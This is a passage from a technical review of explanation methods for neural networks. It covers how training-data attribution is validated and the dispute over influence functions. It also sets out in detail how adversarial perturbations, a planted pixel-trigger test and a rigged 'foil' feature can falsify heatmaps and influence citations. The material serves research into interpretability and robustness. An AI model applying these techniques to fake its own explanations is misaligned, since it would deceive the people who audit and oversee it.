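| B, C | 6 | 2.8 | 3 | 2 |
| A, D | 5 | 2.1 | 4 | 4 |
| B, D | 4 | 2.0 | 5 | 5 |
| C, D | 2 | 0.8 | 6 | 6 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 6, so the LDS is 1 − 36/210 = 0.83. This is high, even though the sums wrongly put A and B first. They are wrong because B is a near-copy of A and adds almost nothing once the network has been trained on A.

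Adding up individual scores can fail more badly when training examples only work together. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives a case with four groups of training data, in which the output is 1 if the network has trained on at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4, and 0 otherwise. The groups are equally important, so a fair division of credit gives each 0.25. The predicted output for every pair of groups is then 0.5, although four of the pairs give 1 and two give 0. No set of individual scores would rank all four pairs that give 1 above both pairs that give 0.

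A high LDS is also weak evidence that the three examples a user sees are the three that most influenced the prediction. If each of 100 subsets omits a random 1% of the data, any given example is missing from only one of them on average. The LDS then depends mostly on how accurate the scores are in aggregate.

Random variation between training runs lowers the LDS even for a perfect method. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, work out by how much. Let $\lambda$ be the variance that comes from training randomness divided by the variance that comes from changing the subset. With $R$ training runs per subset, the correlation shrinks to

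$$\rho_R=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

They estimated a median $\lambda$ of 3.43 for a small image network on CIFAR-10. For the language models GPT-2 and BERT, the medians were 0.39 and 0.19, with BERT tested on a question-answering task. When $\lambda$ is 3.43, a perfect method would get a correlation of about 0.48 with one run per subset, 0.77 with five and 0.92 with twenty. When $\lambda$ is 0.19, it would get 0.92 with a single run. The formula is for ordinary correlation, but rank correlations differed from it by at most about 0.02 in their tests. Published scores from different numbers of runs are therefore hard to compare, particularly for image networks.

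Vary and colleagues correct for the noise by training at least two networks on each subset, estimating it from the differences between them, and subtracting its contribution from the score. This reproduced the usual five-run scores with two to five times fewer training runs. Using few subsets also biases the score. With a correction for this bias, 32 subsets gave as accurate an estimate as 96 had without it.

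The brittleness test measures how many of the top-ranked training examples must be removed before the prediction flips. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, took 100 test images that a network classified correctly. For each image, they removed the highest-ranked training images of the same class, retrained the network from scratch and checked whether it now misclassified the image, then repeated this with larger removals. A method does well if small removals flip many predictions. This test comes closer than the LDS to testing the citations because it removes the examples the method ranks highest. But methods that rank examples one at a time can fill much of the list with near-duplicates. Removing many training images of roses can also flip the prediction for a borderline rose simply because the class has shrunk.

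Tailor and colleagues point out that a flip doesn't show that the removed examples drove the original prediction, so they also ran a test with a known cause. They stamped a 3-by-3-pixel pattern on 50 training images from each class of CIFAR-10, 1% of the data in total, and relabelled those images as the next class. The network learned to predict the next class for images with the pattern. For a stamped test image, the correct citations are the 50 training images with the same stamp. A search for the nearest embeddings put 98.5% of them in its top 50, and one of the paper's proposed methods found all of them. Influence functions with EK-FAC found 5.8%, and TRAK found 0.9%, no better than random choice.

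TRAK had been among the best methods in the brittleness test on the same dataset, so doing well on that test doesn't guarantee that a method will find a known cause. The planted test has its own bias, because a conspicuous stamp that decides the class probably gives the stamped images similar embeddings. Ordinary predictions also rarely have such a clear cause.

### The dispute over influence functions

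Koh and Liang reported good agreement between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining on an image network with 2,600 weights. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether this held for larger networks. They took the 40 training images with the highest influence on a test image, removed each in turn and retrained. For the handwritten digit with the highest test loss, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.87 on the small network, 0.51 on one with 44,000 weights and 0.22 on ResNet-50, a much deeper network. They attributed part of the decline to the second derivatives of the loss, which grew with depth in their smallest experiments. Influence functions use a linear estimate, which becomes inaccurate when the gradient changes quickly with the weights.

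The correlation depended on weight decay, a penalty on large weights, as well as on depth. Weight decay raised it from 0.51 to 0.97 on a tiny network that classified flowers from four measurements, but some networks on CIFAR-10 did better without it. The correlation also varied with the test input, ranging from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images on a small digit network trained with weight decay. An average over many predictions is therefore little help in judging whether the citations for one prediction are right.

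For two random test photographs from ImageNet, the correlation between the formula's estimates and the measured effects was below 0.15. The error may lie as much in the measured effects as in the formula. To save computation, Basu and colleagues followed Koh and Liang and started each retraining from the finished weights. When they continued training for the same two passes with no image removed, the loss on one of the test photographs fell by 0.679. The effect of removing one of 1.2 million training images would be hard to detect against a shift that large. Basu and colleagues suggested measuring the effect of groups of images instead, as the LDS does.

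In a 2022 reply, *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues argued that the influence-function formula is a good estimate of something other than the effect of retraining. They traced most of the mismatch between the formula and retraining to the many weight settings that fit the data equally well, to damping, and to training that stops before the loss reaches its minimum. Errors from the linear approximation and the approximate inverse were at least ten times smaller on most networks. When training stops early, retraining from the final weights mixes the effect of removing an example with the effect of training for longer, as happened on ImageNet.

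Bae and colleagues call the quantity that the formula does estimate the proximal Bregman response. This is the small adjustment to the finished model described earlier: the network does worse on one example $z$, while its predictions on the training data and its weights $\hat\theta$ stay close to what they were. The adjusted weights minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,f_{\hat\theta}(x_i)\big)\;-\;\frac1n L(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2,$$

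where $D_i$, a Bregman divergence, measures how far the new prediction on example $i$ has moved from the old one, and $\lambda$ is now the damping constant. For a squared loss, $D_i$ is half the squared difference between the two predictions. The training labels of the other examples hardly matter any more, because the finished network's own predictions have taken their place.

In the earlier model that estimates the mean of 1, 2 and 6, retraining without the 6 gives 1.5, while the influence function with a damping constant of 1 predicts 2.5. That is a poor estimate of retraining, but a good estimate of the proximal Bregman response, which is 2.4 when the expression above is minimised with the same damping.

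Bae and colleagues found the same in real networks. For each network, they deleted 20 random training images of handwritten digits, one at a time, and compared the influence function's predictions with three measurements. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
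| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 deletions, a correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 could easily be due to chance, but the values in the right-hand column are clearly higher than those in the others. The retraining results are worse than those of Basu and colleagues. I expect this is partly because random training images have smaller effects than the 40 most influential ones.

 

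This quantity works for finding mislabelled examples, as Bae and colleagues show, because a wrong label stands out however the network came to fit it. It is less suitable for someone who asks where a prediction came from. If the training data in the model above had been 2, 3 and 4, the estimate would still be 3, and the response to "removing" a 6 would still be 2.4, even though the data never contained a 6. The proximal Bregman response describes how the finished model relates one example to another, whereas citing a training example usually implies something about how the model was trained. Bae and colleagues' reply justifies the formula mathematically, but Basu and colleagues' warning still applies to anyone who reads its output as the effect of leaving an example out.

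### Accuracy when the training run is fixed

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, estimates the effect of retraining much more accurately, partly because they define retraining more narrowly, as repeating a single run with the same starting weights and data order. They split the error of any attribution method into a part that a better method could remove and a part that comes from random variation between runs, which no method can predict from the data. Fixing the starting weights and data order makes the random part zero.

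MAGIC was tested by removing random 1% subsets of the training data, retraining under the same fixed conditions and computing the linear datamodeling score (LDS). For a small image network on CIFAR-10, MAGIC scored 0.96, and the earlier methods TRAK and EK-FAC scored about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion weights, fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the earlier methods scored no better than chance. MAGIC's scores fell as the removals grew towards 20% of the data, where a linear estimate is less accurate.

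The comparison somewhat disadvantages the earlier methods because they are designed to predict the average over many runs. Even a perfect prediction of that average would miss whatever is specific to one run, which seems to be a large share on CIFAR-10, judging by Vary and colleagues' figures. But this is unlikely to explain the whole gap, especially for the fine-tuned language model.

MAGIC took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor to explain a single CIFAR-10 prediction, three to five times as long as training the network. The method also requires training to be smooth. One way to achieve this is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out everything the network learned in those steps.

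Methods that follow the training run and need less computation have improved too. Many assume plain gradient descent, but most developers use AdamW, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales the step for each weight. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, built AdamW into the formula and compared the scores with the measured effect of skipping one example at one training step. For GPT-2, the rank correlation rose from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84, depending on the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. For a fine-tuned Llama model with a billion weights, it rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest. The remaining error grew with the step size and the number of steps still to come, because each step adds a small approximation error.

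The same problem appeared on a larger scale in November 2026, when *MathaMAGICal* tested MAGIC on language models trained from scratch. The models had 86 million or 152 million weights and learned from a mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic. The test problems combined two operations in an order that the training data left out, such as adding and then multiplying. Over the full run of 30,518 steps, the smaller model's gradients grew until 44.7% of the scores were too large for the computer to represent. Limiting the gradients' growth gave finite scores, but the LDS was only 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs. Because the limits change the derivative, this was a failure of a modified MAGIC, and each LDS figure comes from only 12 retrained subsets. But nobody has shown that the exact version can handle a run like this.

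Attribution worked much better over short stretches of training. Starting from four saved checkpoints of the larger model, the researchers attributed only the next 100 steps and checked the scores against 48 retrainings per stretch, each with 1% of the data removed. The median LDS was 0.86 for the stretch where the skill first appeared and 0.99 for the other three. A simple product of gradients at the starting checkpoint scored 0.21 and 0.13 on the two stretches where it was tested. Attribution failed over longer stretches. In the smaller model, with 256 blocks of text per step, the LDS fell from between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps to 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. The LDS also depended on batch size, so 100 steps isn't a general limit.

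MAGIC fixes one run, so it supports the claim that this network, with its particular starting weights and order of examples, would have been less confident without a certain photograph. An average over runs supports the broader claim that networks trained on these data would tend to be less confident without it. Someone contesting a decision by a deployed model has good reason to want the claim about that model. But the result may be largely specific to the training run. *MathaMAGICal* reports that changing the random seed, batch size or optimiser produced rankings of the same blocks of text whose correlations with the originals were at most 0.09. A list of citations can therefore be right for one network but useless as a guide to how the examples usually affect networks trained on the dataset. Averaging MAGIC's scores over several runs would support the broader claim, but would take several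 times as much computation.

Patterns across whole types of data did carry over between runs. Worked arithmetic examples made up 2.6 times their fair share of the most helpful 5% of blocks when the skill was appearing, and 2.4 times their fair share of the most harmful 5%. When the researchers removed all the worked examples and trained for eight passes over the rest, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random removal of the same size. A user who saw one worked example cited as harmful could easily conclude that the model would be better off without such examples. (The test problems used the same format as the worked examples, which accounts for some of their importance.)

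### Explanations built into the prediction

Another approach makes the training examples part of the decision, so nobody has to estimate their effect on it. Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, train a language model as usual, take the embeddings from its second-to-last layer, and replace the final step with a simple classifier. One version finds the training texts with the nearest embeddings and predicts the most common label among them, so those texts fully explain the vote. Other versions use a decision tree or clusters, and predict the most common label among the training texts in the same leaf or cluster.

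The nearest-neighbour replacement changed accuracy by less than one percentage point for each of three language models on two tasks, detecting toxic statements and judging whether one sentence follows from another. However, it missed more toxic statements with one of the models, DeBERTa. For every test input, Su and colleagues found a set of training texts whose removal flipped the nearest-neighbour prediction, with a median size of 211 texts on the toxicity task. An earlier method for linear classifiers found such a set for about 27% of inputs.

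However, Su and colleagues removed texts from the vote only after the language model had learned from every training text, so the removals did not change the embeddings. A text with no vote may still have influenced the embeddings that determined which texts were nearest, and the explanation leaves that influence out.

Su and colleagues state that their explanations are faithful to the replacement classifier and not to the original network. The two could often disagree even if they are equally accurate: if each gets 83 out of 100 statements right but they make their mistakes on different statements, they disagree on as many as 34. Even where they agree, the original network may have reached the answer differently. The citations explain how the deployed system voted if a company deploys the replacement, but they are at best indirect evidence of how it reached its prediction if the company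 deploys the original network and uses the replacement only to produce citations.

Prototype networks avoid this problem because the same network makes the prediction and supplies the explanation. But they usually display only the most similar prototypes, and *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) shows that these are often not enough to determine the prediction. In its example, a network tells emperor penguins from royal penguins using five prototypes. A photograph has similarities of 1, 3, 1, 8 and 2 to them, and the learned weights turn these into a score of 47 for "emperor" and 115 for "royal". The network displays the strongest match, a royal penguin's beak, with its similarity of 8. Another photograph, with similarities of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2, scores 137 for "emperor" and 115 for "royal", so the network predicts "emperor"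 but displays the same explanation.

Soria and colleagues build an abductive latent explanation by listing prototypes, most similar first, until no possible similarity values for the remaining prototypes could change the predicted class. In the first photograph, adding the next most similar prototype, with a similarity of 3, is enough. The other three similarities can then be at most 3, and even with the values most favourable to "emperor", it scores 81 points against 95 for "royal".

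Real networks needed far longer lists to guarantee a prediction. Each network began training with ten prototypes per class, and the table gives the average length of the list needed.

| Dataset | Prototypes at the start | Needed when correct | Needed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100 | 8.8 | no errors in the sample |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 867.6 | 940.8 |
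| Car models | 1,960 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| Bird species | 2,000 | 217.0 | 352.0 |

On average, the usual display of ten prototypes was enough only for the digits. The standard is strict because the guarantee covers every combination of similarities within the bounds, even those no real photograph would produce, so shorter lists may be enough in practice. Soria and colleagues also tightened the bounds by using the known distances between prototypes. This cut the average for correct CIFAR-10 predictions from 36.9 to 6.6, but on the larger photographs this version needed hundreds of pairs of prototypes and image regions. A full list of similarities and weights would reproduce the network's score exactly, but few people could understand a list of 2,000.

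## Perturbing an input to change its feature scores

In a label-preserving attack on feature attribution, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ to an image $x$, of at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel value, that moves the scores $E(x+\delta)$ furthest from $E(x)$ without changing the predicted class. Ghorbani and colleagues scale the absolute values of the scores to add up to 1, so doubling every score counts as no change, and the attacker has to move importance from some pixels to others.

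What counts as "far" depends on the attacker's aim. Ghorbani and colleagues tried three measures:

$$D_{\text{top-}k}=-\sum_{i\in B}E_i(x+\delta),\qquad D_{\text{centre}}=\|C(x+\delta)-C(x)\|_2,\qquad D_{\text{target}}=\sum_{i\in A}E_i(x+\delta).$$

The top-*k* attack lowers the total score of $B$, the *k* pixels that ranked highest in the original image, regardless of which other pixels gain importance. The centre-of-mass attack moves $C$, the average pixel position weighted by the scores. If columns 10 and 20 each hold half the importance, the centre is at column 15; if the shares change to 10% and 90%, it moves to column 19. The targeted attack raises the total score of a region $A$ that the attacker chooses. In a photograph that the network correctly classified as a trailer truck, this attack moved the bright part of the heatmap to a cloud above the truck.

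All three attacks compute the gradient of $D$ with respect to every pixel value, raise or lower each value by 0.5 according to the gradient's sign, and limit its total change to $\varepsilon$. After 300 such steps, they return the image with the largest $D$ among those that the network still assigns to the original class.

Computing that gradient is a problem for networks built from ReLUs. A gradient heatmap consists of first derivatives, so its own gradient consists of second derivatives. A ReLU is two straight lines joined at a corner, and its second derivative is 0 everywhere except at the corner. Consider a network that outputs the larger of two inputs:

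$$\max(x_1,x_2)=x_2+\max(0,\,x_1-x_2).$$

At (5.01, 5) the score is 5.01 and the gradient is (1, 0), so all the importance is on the first input. At (5, 5.01) the score is the same but the gradient is (0, 1). Changing each input by 0.01 has moved all the importance to the second input. The second derivatives at the starting point are all 0, so an attacker cannot use them to choose which direction to change the inputs.

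Attackers therefore replace each ReLU with a smooth function, the softplus, while they compute the attack:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac1\beta\log\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big).$$

The larger $\beta$ is, the more closely the curve follows the ReLU. With $\beta=100$, the gradient at (5.01, 5) is about (0.73, 0.27), and it changes steadily as the inputs move, so the attacker can use that change to guide the attack. The attacker then tests the finished image on the original ReLU network, where it still works because the two networks have nearly the same heatmaps when $\beta$ is large.

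### Results on 512 photographs

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs on SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network. They explained the predictions with the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. For comparison, they raised or lowered each pixel value by 8 at random.

For all three methods, this random noise alone left, on average, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000. Two unrelated rankings of a 224-by-224 image would share about 2% of their top 1,000 pixels, so some of the original ranking survived. But the exact ranking of single pixels is unreliable even without an attacker. The overall shape of the heatmaps changed much less, since the noise mostly reshuffled scores among nearby pixels.

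The top-*k* and centre-of-mass attacks lowered rank correlation and top-1,000 overlap by similar amounts, and by far more than noise did. The centre-of-mass attack changed the feature scores more visibly. The network's predicted class never changed, and its confidence hardly did. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack, perhaps because it averages gradients from 100 points between the baseline and the image, which dilutes a sudden change at any one of them. There is no average result for the targeted attack, because each image needs its own target region.

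### Imposing a chosen heatmap

Dombrowski and colleagues went further and chose the entire heatmap. Given a target map $h^t$, they used gradient descent to find an altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$\|h(x')-h^t\|^2+\gamma\,\|g(x')-g(x)\|^2,$$

where $h$ is the explanation, $g$ is the network's output and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the second term counts. The first term pulls the heatmap towards the target. The second keeps all the class outputs close to their original values, which is a stricter requirement than keeping the same top class. Nothing in the formula limits the size of the change to the image. Dombrowski and colleagues instead measured afterwards how closely the altered photographs resembled the originals, so their results don't correspond to a fixed limit such as 8.

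The experiments tested six methods on VGG-16, a convolutional network, using 100 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs for each method. The methods were the gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, relevance propagation and pattern attribution, which multiplies the weights by learned patterns during the backward pass. The target in each run was the heatmap of another random photograph. In one example, a photograph of a dog ended up with the heatmap of a cat. The target can also be an image of text, and one manipulated heatmap reads "this explanation was manipulated".

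The altered images' heatmaps closely matched their targets for all six methods. Every photograph kept its predicted class, and the median change in the network's output was on the order of 0.001, so someone monitoring only the outputs would notice almost nothing. The attack also worked on the gradient maps of AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, and on relevance propagation for CIFAR-10.

An attack that produces a heatmap of the attacker's choosing is also a more serious threat than one that only scrambles the heatmap. A doctor might distrust a heatmap that highlights the empty corner of a scan, but would have little reason to distrust one that highlights the wrong lump.

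### Why a small change is enough

If an image changes by a small $\delta$, its gradient changes by approximately

$$\nabla S(x+\delta)-\nabla S(x)\approx H\delta,$$

where $S$ is the class score and $H$ is the Hessian. Here the Hessian holds the second derivatives of the score with respect to the pixel values, whereas the one in an influence function holds second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. A linear model has $H=0$, so its gradient is the same for every input and no attack can move it. A network has to be nonlinear for the attack to work, and the attacker looks for a $\delta$ that $H$ magnifies.

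The number of inputs matters as well. Ghorbani and colleagues analyse a model with a single nonlinear unit, $S=g(w\cdot x)$, where $w$ holds the weights. The relative change in each feature's score is

$$(w\cdot\delta)\,\frac{g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}.$$

An attacker who changes every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign makes $w\cdot\delta$ equal to $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights are all the same size and their squares add up to 1, that sum is the square root of the number of inputs, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 inputs) and 388 for an ImageNet image (150,528 inputs). With random noise of the same size, the positive and negative effects mostly cancel out, so $w\cdot\delta$ is typically about $\varepsilon$ however many inputs there are. CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack than ImageNet images, which fits this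 analysis, but the two experiments also used different networks.

This model explains the size of the effect better than it explains the change in the heatmap. All its scores grow or shrink by the same factor, so the pixels keep the same ranking and the normalised heatmap doesn't change. Rankings can change only if different units respond to different combinations of pixels, as in the network that outputs the larger of two inputs.

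The single-unit model also can't explain why the prediction stays the same, since the direction that most changes its scores is the one that most changes its output. In deeper networks these directions differ. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between them for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and found them roughly perpendicular. Two random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions are nearly perpendicular too, so the measurement suggests that the explanation's vulnerability to perturbation is largely unrelated to the prediction's. An attacker can therefore change the explanation while barely affecting the class.

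Dombrowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. All the inputs that give the network a particular output form a surface, like a contour line on a map but with many more dimensions. The gradient at any point is perpendicular to this surface. An attacker who keeps the output constant has to move along the surface, so the explanation can change direction only as fast as the surface bends.

For example, a circle's curvature is 1 divided by its radius. Moving a distance of 1 along a circle of radius 10 turns the perpendicular by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), while moving the same distance along a circle of radius 0.5 turns it by 2 radians (about 115 degrees).

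For a softplus network, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that

$$\|h(p)-h(p_0)\|\ \le\ |\lambda_{\max}|\;d_g(p,p_0)\ \le\ \beta\,C\,d_g(p,p_0).$$

Here $h$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, $p$ and $p_0$ are two nearby inputs with the same output, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the surface in that neighbourhood. The distance $d_g$ is the length of the shortest route along the surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The theorem also requires that the gradient never gets too close to zero in the neighbourhood. The proof bounds the network's second derivatives, uses that bound to cap the curvature, and then adds up the most the gradient could turn along the route.

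The bound allows similar images to have very different heatmaps if the surface bends sharply, or if the route along it is much longer than the straight line between the images. For example, the surface bends sharply in the network that outputs the larger of two inputs. All the inputs with a score of 5.01 lie on two straight lines that meet at a right angle. The route from (5.01, 5) to (5, 5.01) goes round this corner and is only 0.02 long, but the gradient turns by 90 degrees. With softplus and $\beta=1$, the corner becomes a gentle curve and the gradient moves only from about (0.503, 0.497) to (0.497, 0.503), so smoothing is a natural remedy.

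The formula gives an upper bound on the change, so a large value doesn't prove that an attack will succeed. For a ReLU network, which corresponds to an infinite $\beta$, it sets no limit. It applies only to the gradient method. Dombrowski and colleagues expect something similar to hold for relevance propagation, since their attack also worked on it, but they don't prove it.

### Attacks without the weights

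The attacks described so far need the network's weights. In *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022) imposed chosen heatmaps using only the network's outputs and heatmaps. Their algorithm, AttaXAI, tries many random perturbations of the image and measures how close each heatmap comes to the target and how much the output changes. It then moves the image in the direction that did best on average. Because it compares images a finite distance apart, it can detect a jump at a ReLU's corner and doesn't need to replace the ReLU with softplus.

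Tamam and colleagues tested five explanation methods on two ImageNet networks and two CIFAR-100 networks, using 100 pairs of images for each combination of network and method. The predicted class never changed. Each image took up to 50,000 queries, although many runs stopped improving after about 25,000. The plain gradient was the easiest method to manipulate. Guided backpropagation was the hardest on three of the networks, but on the fourth, Inception, it was among the easiest. Its resistance is little reason to prefer it, because its heatmaps hardly change even when all the network's weights are random.

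*eXIAA*, published in November 2025, contrasts itself with earlier attacks that needed access to the model, but AttaXAI had already removed that requirement. What *is* new is the cost: it replaces thousands of queries with one blending step. Suppose the original photograph shows a dog and the network's second choice is "cat". The attacker takes the cat photograph that the network classifies most confidently and explains it with the same method that will explain the dog. The explanation identifies which of the cat photograph's pixel values count most in favour of "cat". The attacker then blends a fraction *k* of the positively scored values into the dog photograph:

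$$\hat x_j=(1-\alpha)\,x_j+\alpha\,\bar x_j\quad\text{for the selected values } j,$$

where $x$ is the dog, $\bar x$ is the cat and $\alpha$ is the strength of the blend. All other values stay as they were. With $\alpha=0.03$, no pixel value can change by more than 3% of 255, or about 7.7, which is close to the limit of 8 in the earlier experiments.

The table gives results for ImageNet photographs with $\alpha=0.03$ and the top 20% of positively scored values. The convolutional network is ResNet-18 and the vision transformer is ViT-B16. Each figure is the total absolute change in the scores as a percentage of the original total. The noise columns show the effect of Gaussian noise at the matching setting.

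| Explanation | ResNet-18, attack | ResNet-18, noise | ViT-B16, attack | ViT-B16, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 56.4% | 45.7% | 57.7% | 30.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 52.1% | 45.6% | 49.1% | 17.8% |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 49.0% | 41.9% | 88.6% | 41.1% |

The attacks changed the network's confidence in its original answer by an average of 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points. On ResNet-18, the attack was only modestly better than noise. With the top 1% of values instead of the top 20%, noise changed integrated gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP more than the attack did. Noise also altered the photographs slightly less, as measured by structural similarity.

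*eXIAA* concludes that the vision transformer is more vulnerable than the convolutional network. For DeepLIFT SHAP the gap is large at every setting, but for the other two methods it depends on the strength of the blend. At $\alpha=0.03$ these two methods' maps changed by similar amounts on both networks, but at $\alpha=0.15$ the saliency maps changed by 119.4% on the transformer and 81.7% on ResNet-18. A clearer difference is that the attack outperformed noise by a much wider margin on the transformer for all three methods in the table. The experiment used only one network of each kind, so it can't show whether the architecture is responsible.

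The percentages also depend on the scale of the scores. If every score doubled, the change would be 100%, although the heatmap would look the same and the pixels would rank in the same order. Some of the change in the table may therefore be a change of scale. Ghorbani and colleagues ruled this out by normalising the scores, so the percentages can't be compared with their overlap figures.

Choosing the second-placed class seems to help. On CIFAR-10, where trying every class is practical, images from that class changed the explanations at least as much as images from any other class. Images that the network classified less confidently were less effective.

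### Changing words

Attackers can't change a word by a small numerical amount, so they perturb text by replacing whole words. In *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, Burger and Walter (2025) search for the altered text whose explanation is least similar to the original's. The model must still predict the same class, the text must keep roughly the same meaning, only a limited share of the words may change, and the top words in the original explanation must remain in the new one. They choose replacement words from the nearest neighbours in an embedding space.

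The attack targeted LIME explanations of DistilBERT, a small language model used to classify short texts. An attack on a prediction succeeds when the class changes, but an attack on an explanation has no built-in criterion for success. The researcher has to choose a measure of similarity between the original and new explanations and decide how low it must fall.

The choice of similarity measure can determine the result. In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of attack with nine measures, making 50 altered texts for each measure and threshold. For descriptions of medical symptoms averaging 29 words, the table shows the share of attacks that brought similarity down to 50%. The measure in the last column gives partial credit when a replacement is close in meaning to the original word.

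| Similarity measure | Successful attacks | With credit for synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's distance | 100% | 96% |
| Jaccard index | 98% | 8% |
| Spearman's footrule | 92% | 0% |
| Rank-biased overlap, parameter 0.5 | 24% | 24% |
| Rank-biased overlap, parameter 0.9 | 8% | 0% |

The Jaccard index divides the number of words that two explanations share by the number of different words in both. If an explanation lists six words and the attacker replaces two of them with synonyms, the two explanations share four words out of eight, so their similarity is 50%. An explanation that lists "puked" instead of "vomit" therefore counts as a partial failure, though a reader would learn the same thing from it. Kendall's distance, as the paper defines it, counts the positions where the two lists have different words, so one word moving up can put many others out of place. LIME's random sampling can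 cause such changes without any attack, and *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) had already found LIME inherently unstable on text.

The last column doesn't prove that LIME is stable, however, because Burger and colleagues searched for texts that did badly on the ordinary measures and only then rescored the successes with credit for synonyms. An attacker who used the synonym-aware measure from the start might find more effective changes. The table does show that a success rate for a text attack means little unless the measure is reported with it.

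The number of replacements also matters, because each one tends to damage the text. In one example, four or more replacements produced phrases such as "agony relievers". Burger and Walter looked for attacks with fewer replacements by using a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts, combines the best ones and mutates them. They compared it with the usual greedy search, which works through the words one at a time, on 20 texts from each of two datasets. On the symptom descriptions, with rank-biased overlap at 0.5 and a threshold of 30%, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 45% of texts and the greedy search on 9%, but the genetic algorithm took about 250% more time.

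Changing one word was sometimes enough. Replacing "really sick" with "truly sick" lowered the similarity of the two explanations to 49%, just below a 50% threshold. A drop this large can come from a small change in ranking, because rank-biased overlap with its parameter at 0.5 gives half its weight to the top word. If only the first two words in an explanation swap places, similarity falls to about 50%. On another text, the greedy search reached its 50% threshold by changing "knees" to "hips", which keeps the class but describes a different patient, so the explanation could reasonably change.

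### Methods and models that remain untested

According to Sarpong and Commey, it is well documented that attackers can produce arbitrary attribution maps while barely changing the prediction. The evidence is strong for gradients, gradient-based methods and relevance propagation on moderately sized image classifiers. None of these studies alters an input to attack Grad-CAM, occlusion or Kernel SHAP, and the LIME experiments cover only short texts. DeepLIFT SHAP passes ratios back through the network, so results for it don't automatically apply to versions of SHAP that remove features and query the model.

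Research on LIME and SHAP has often studied a different threat, in which the developer rigs the model. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) tests this threat on three tabular datasets, using models that decide by race or gender. The attack tries to make the explanation attribute the decisions to a "foil" feature instead. It doesn't change people's data, so the test doesn't show what an outsider could do by altering an input to a model that hasn't been rigged.

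Evidence about attention is also limited. *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025) repeated a 2024 experiment on the attention heatmaps of vision transformers under attack. The methods ranked in the same order as in the original, but the size of the attack had less effect.

The largest gap in these experiments is that they don't test large language models. The only language model they include is DistilBERT, which chooses between a few classes, so it is easy to tell whether its prediction has stayed the same. A model that writes a paragraph may change its wording after almost any edit to the prompt, so an attacker would first have to decide which differences count as a changed answer. Longer inputs also make the search slow. Burger and colleagues gave up on film reviews because generating the examples would have taken about 125 days on one graphics processor.

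## Changing which training examples are cited

An attacker who wants to change an influence function's citations has less to compute than one who wants to change a heatmap. Leaving aside the sign convention, the influence of training example $z_i$ on the prediction for an input $x$ is

$$\nabla L(x,\hat\theta)^\top v_i,\qquad v_i=H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta),$$

where $L$ is the loss for the predicted class and $H$ is the Hessian of the average training loss. A positive value means that the example supports the prediction. Altering the input changes only the gradient on the left. The vectors $v_i$ depend on the training set and the finished weights, so the attacker can compute them once and use them against any input.

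Ghorbani and colleagues needed only one step, where their heatmap attacks took 300. They change the image by

$$\delta=-\varepsilon\,\text{sign}\Big(\nabla_x\sum_{i=1}^{3}\nabla L(x,\hat\theta)^\top v_i\Big),$$

which raises or lowers every pixel value by $\varepsilon$, whichever reduces the combined influence of the three highest-ranked training images. If influence were a linear function of the pixels, no other change within the limit would reduce it further. The formula has no term that protects the predicted class.

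The attack is simple partly because it deals only with the network's last layer. There, the gradient of the loss is the input's embedding multiplied by its residual, the gap between the predicted probability and the label. In a network with two classes, the influence of training example $i$ is then proportional to

$$r\,r_i\;f^\top H^{-1}f_i,$$

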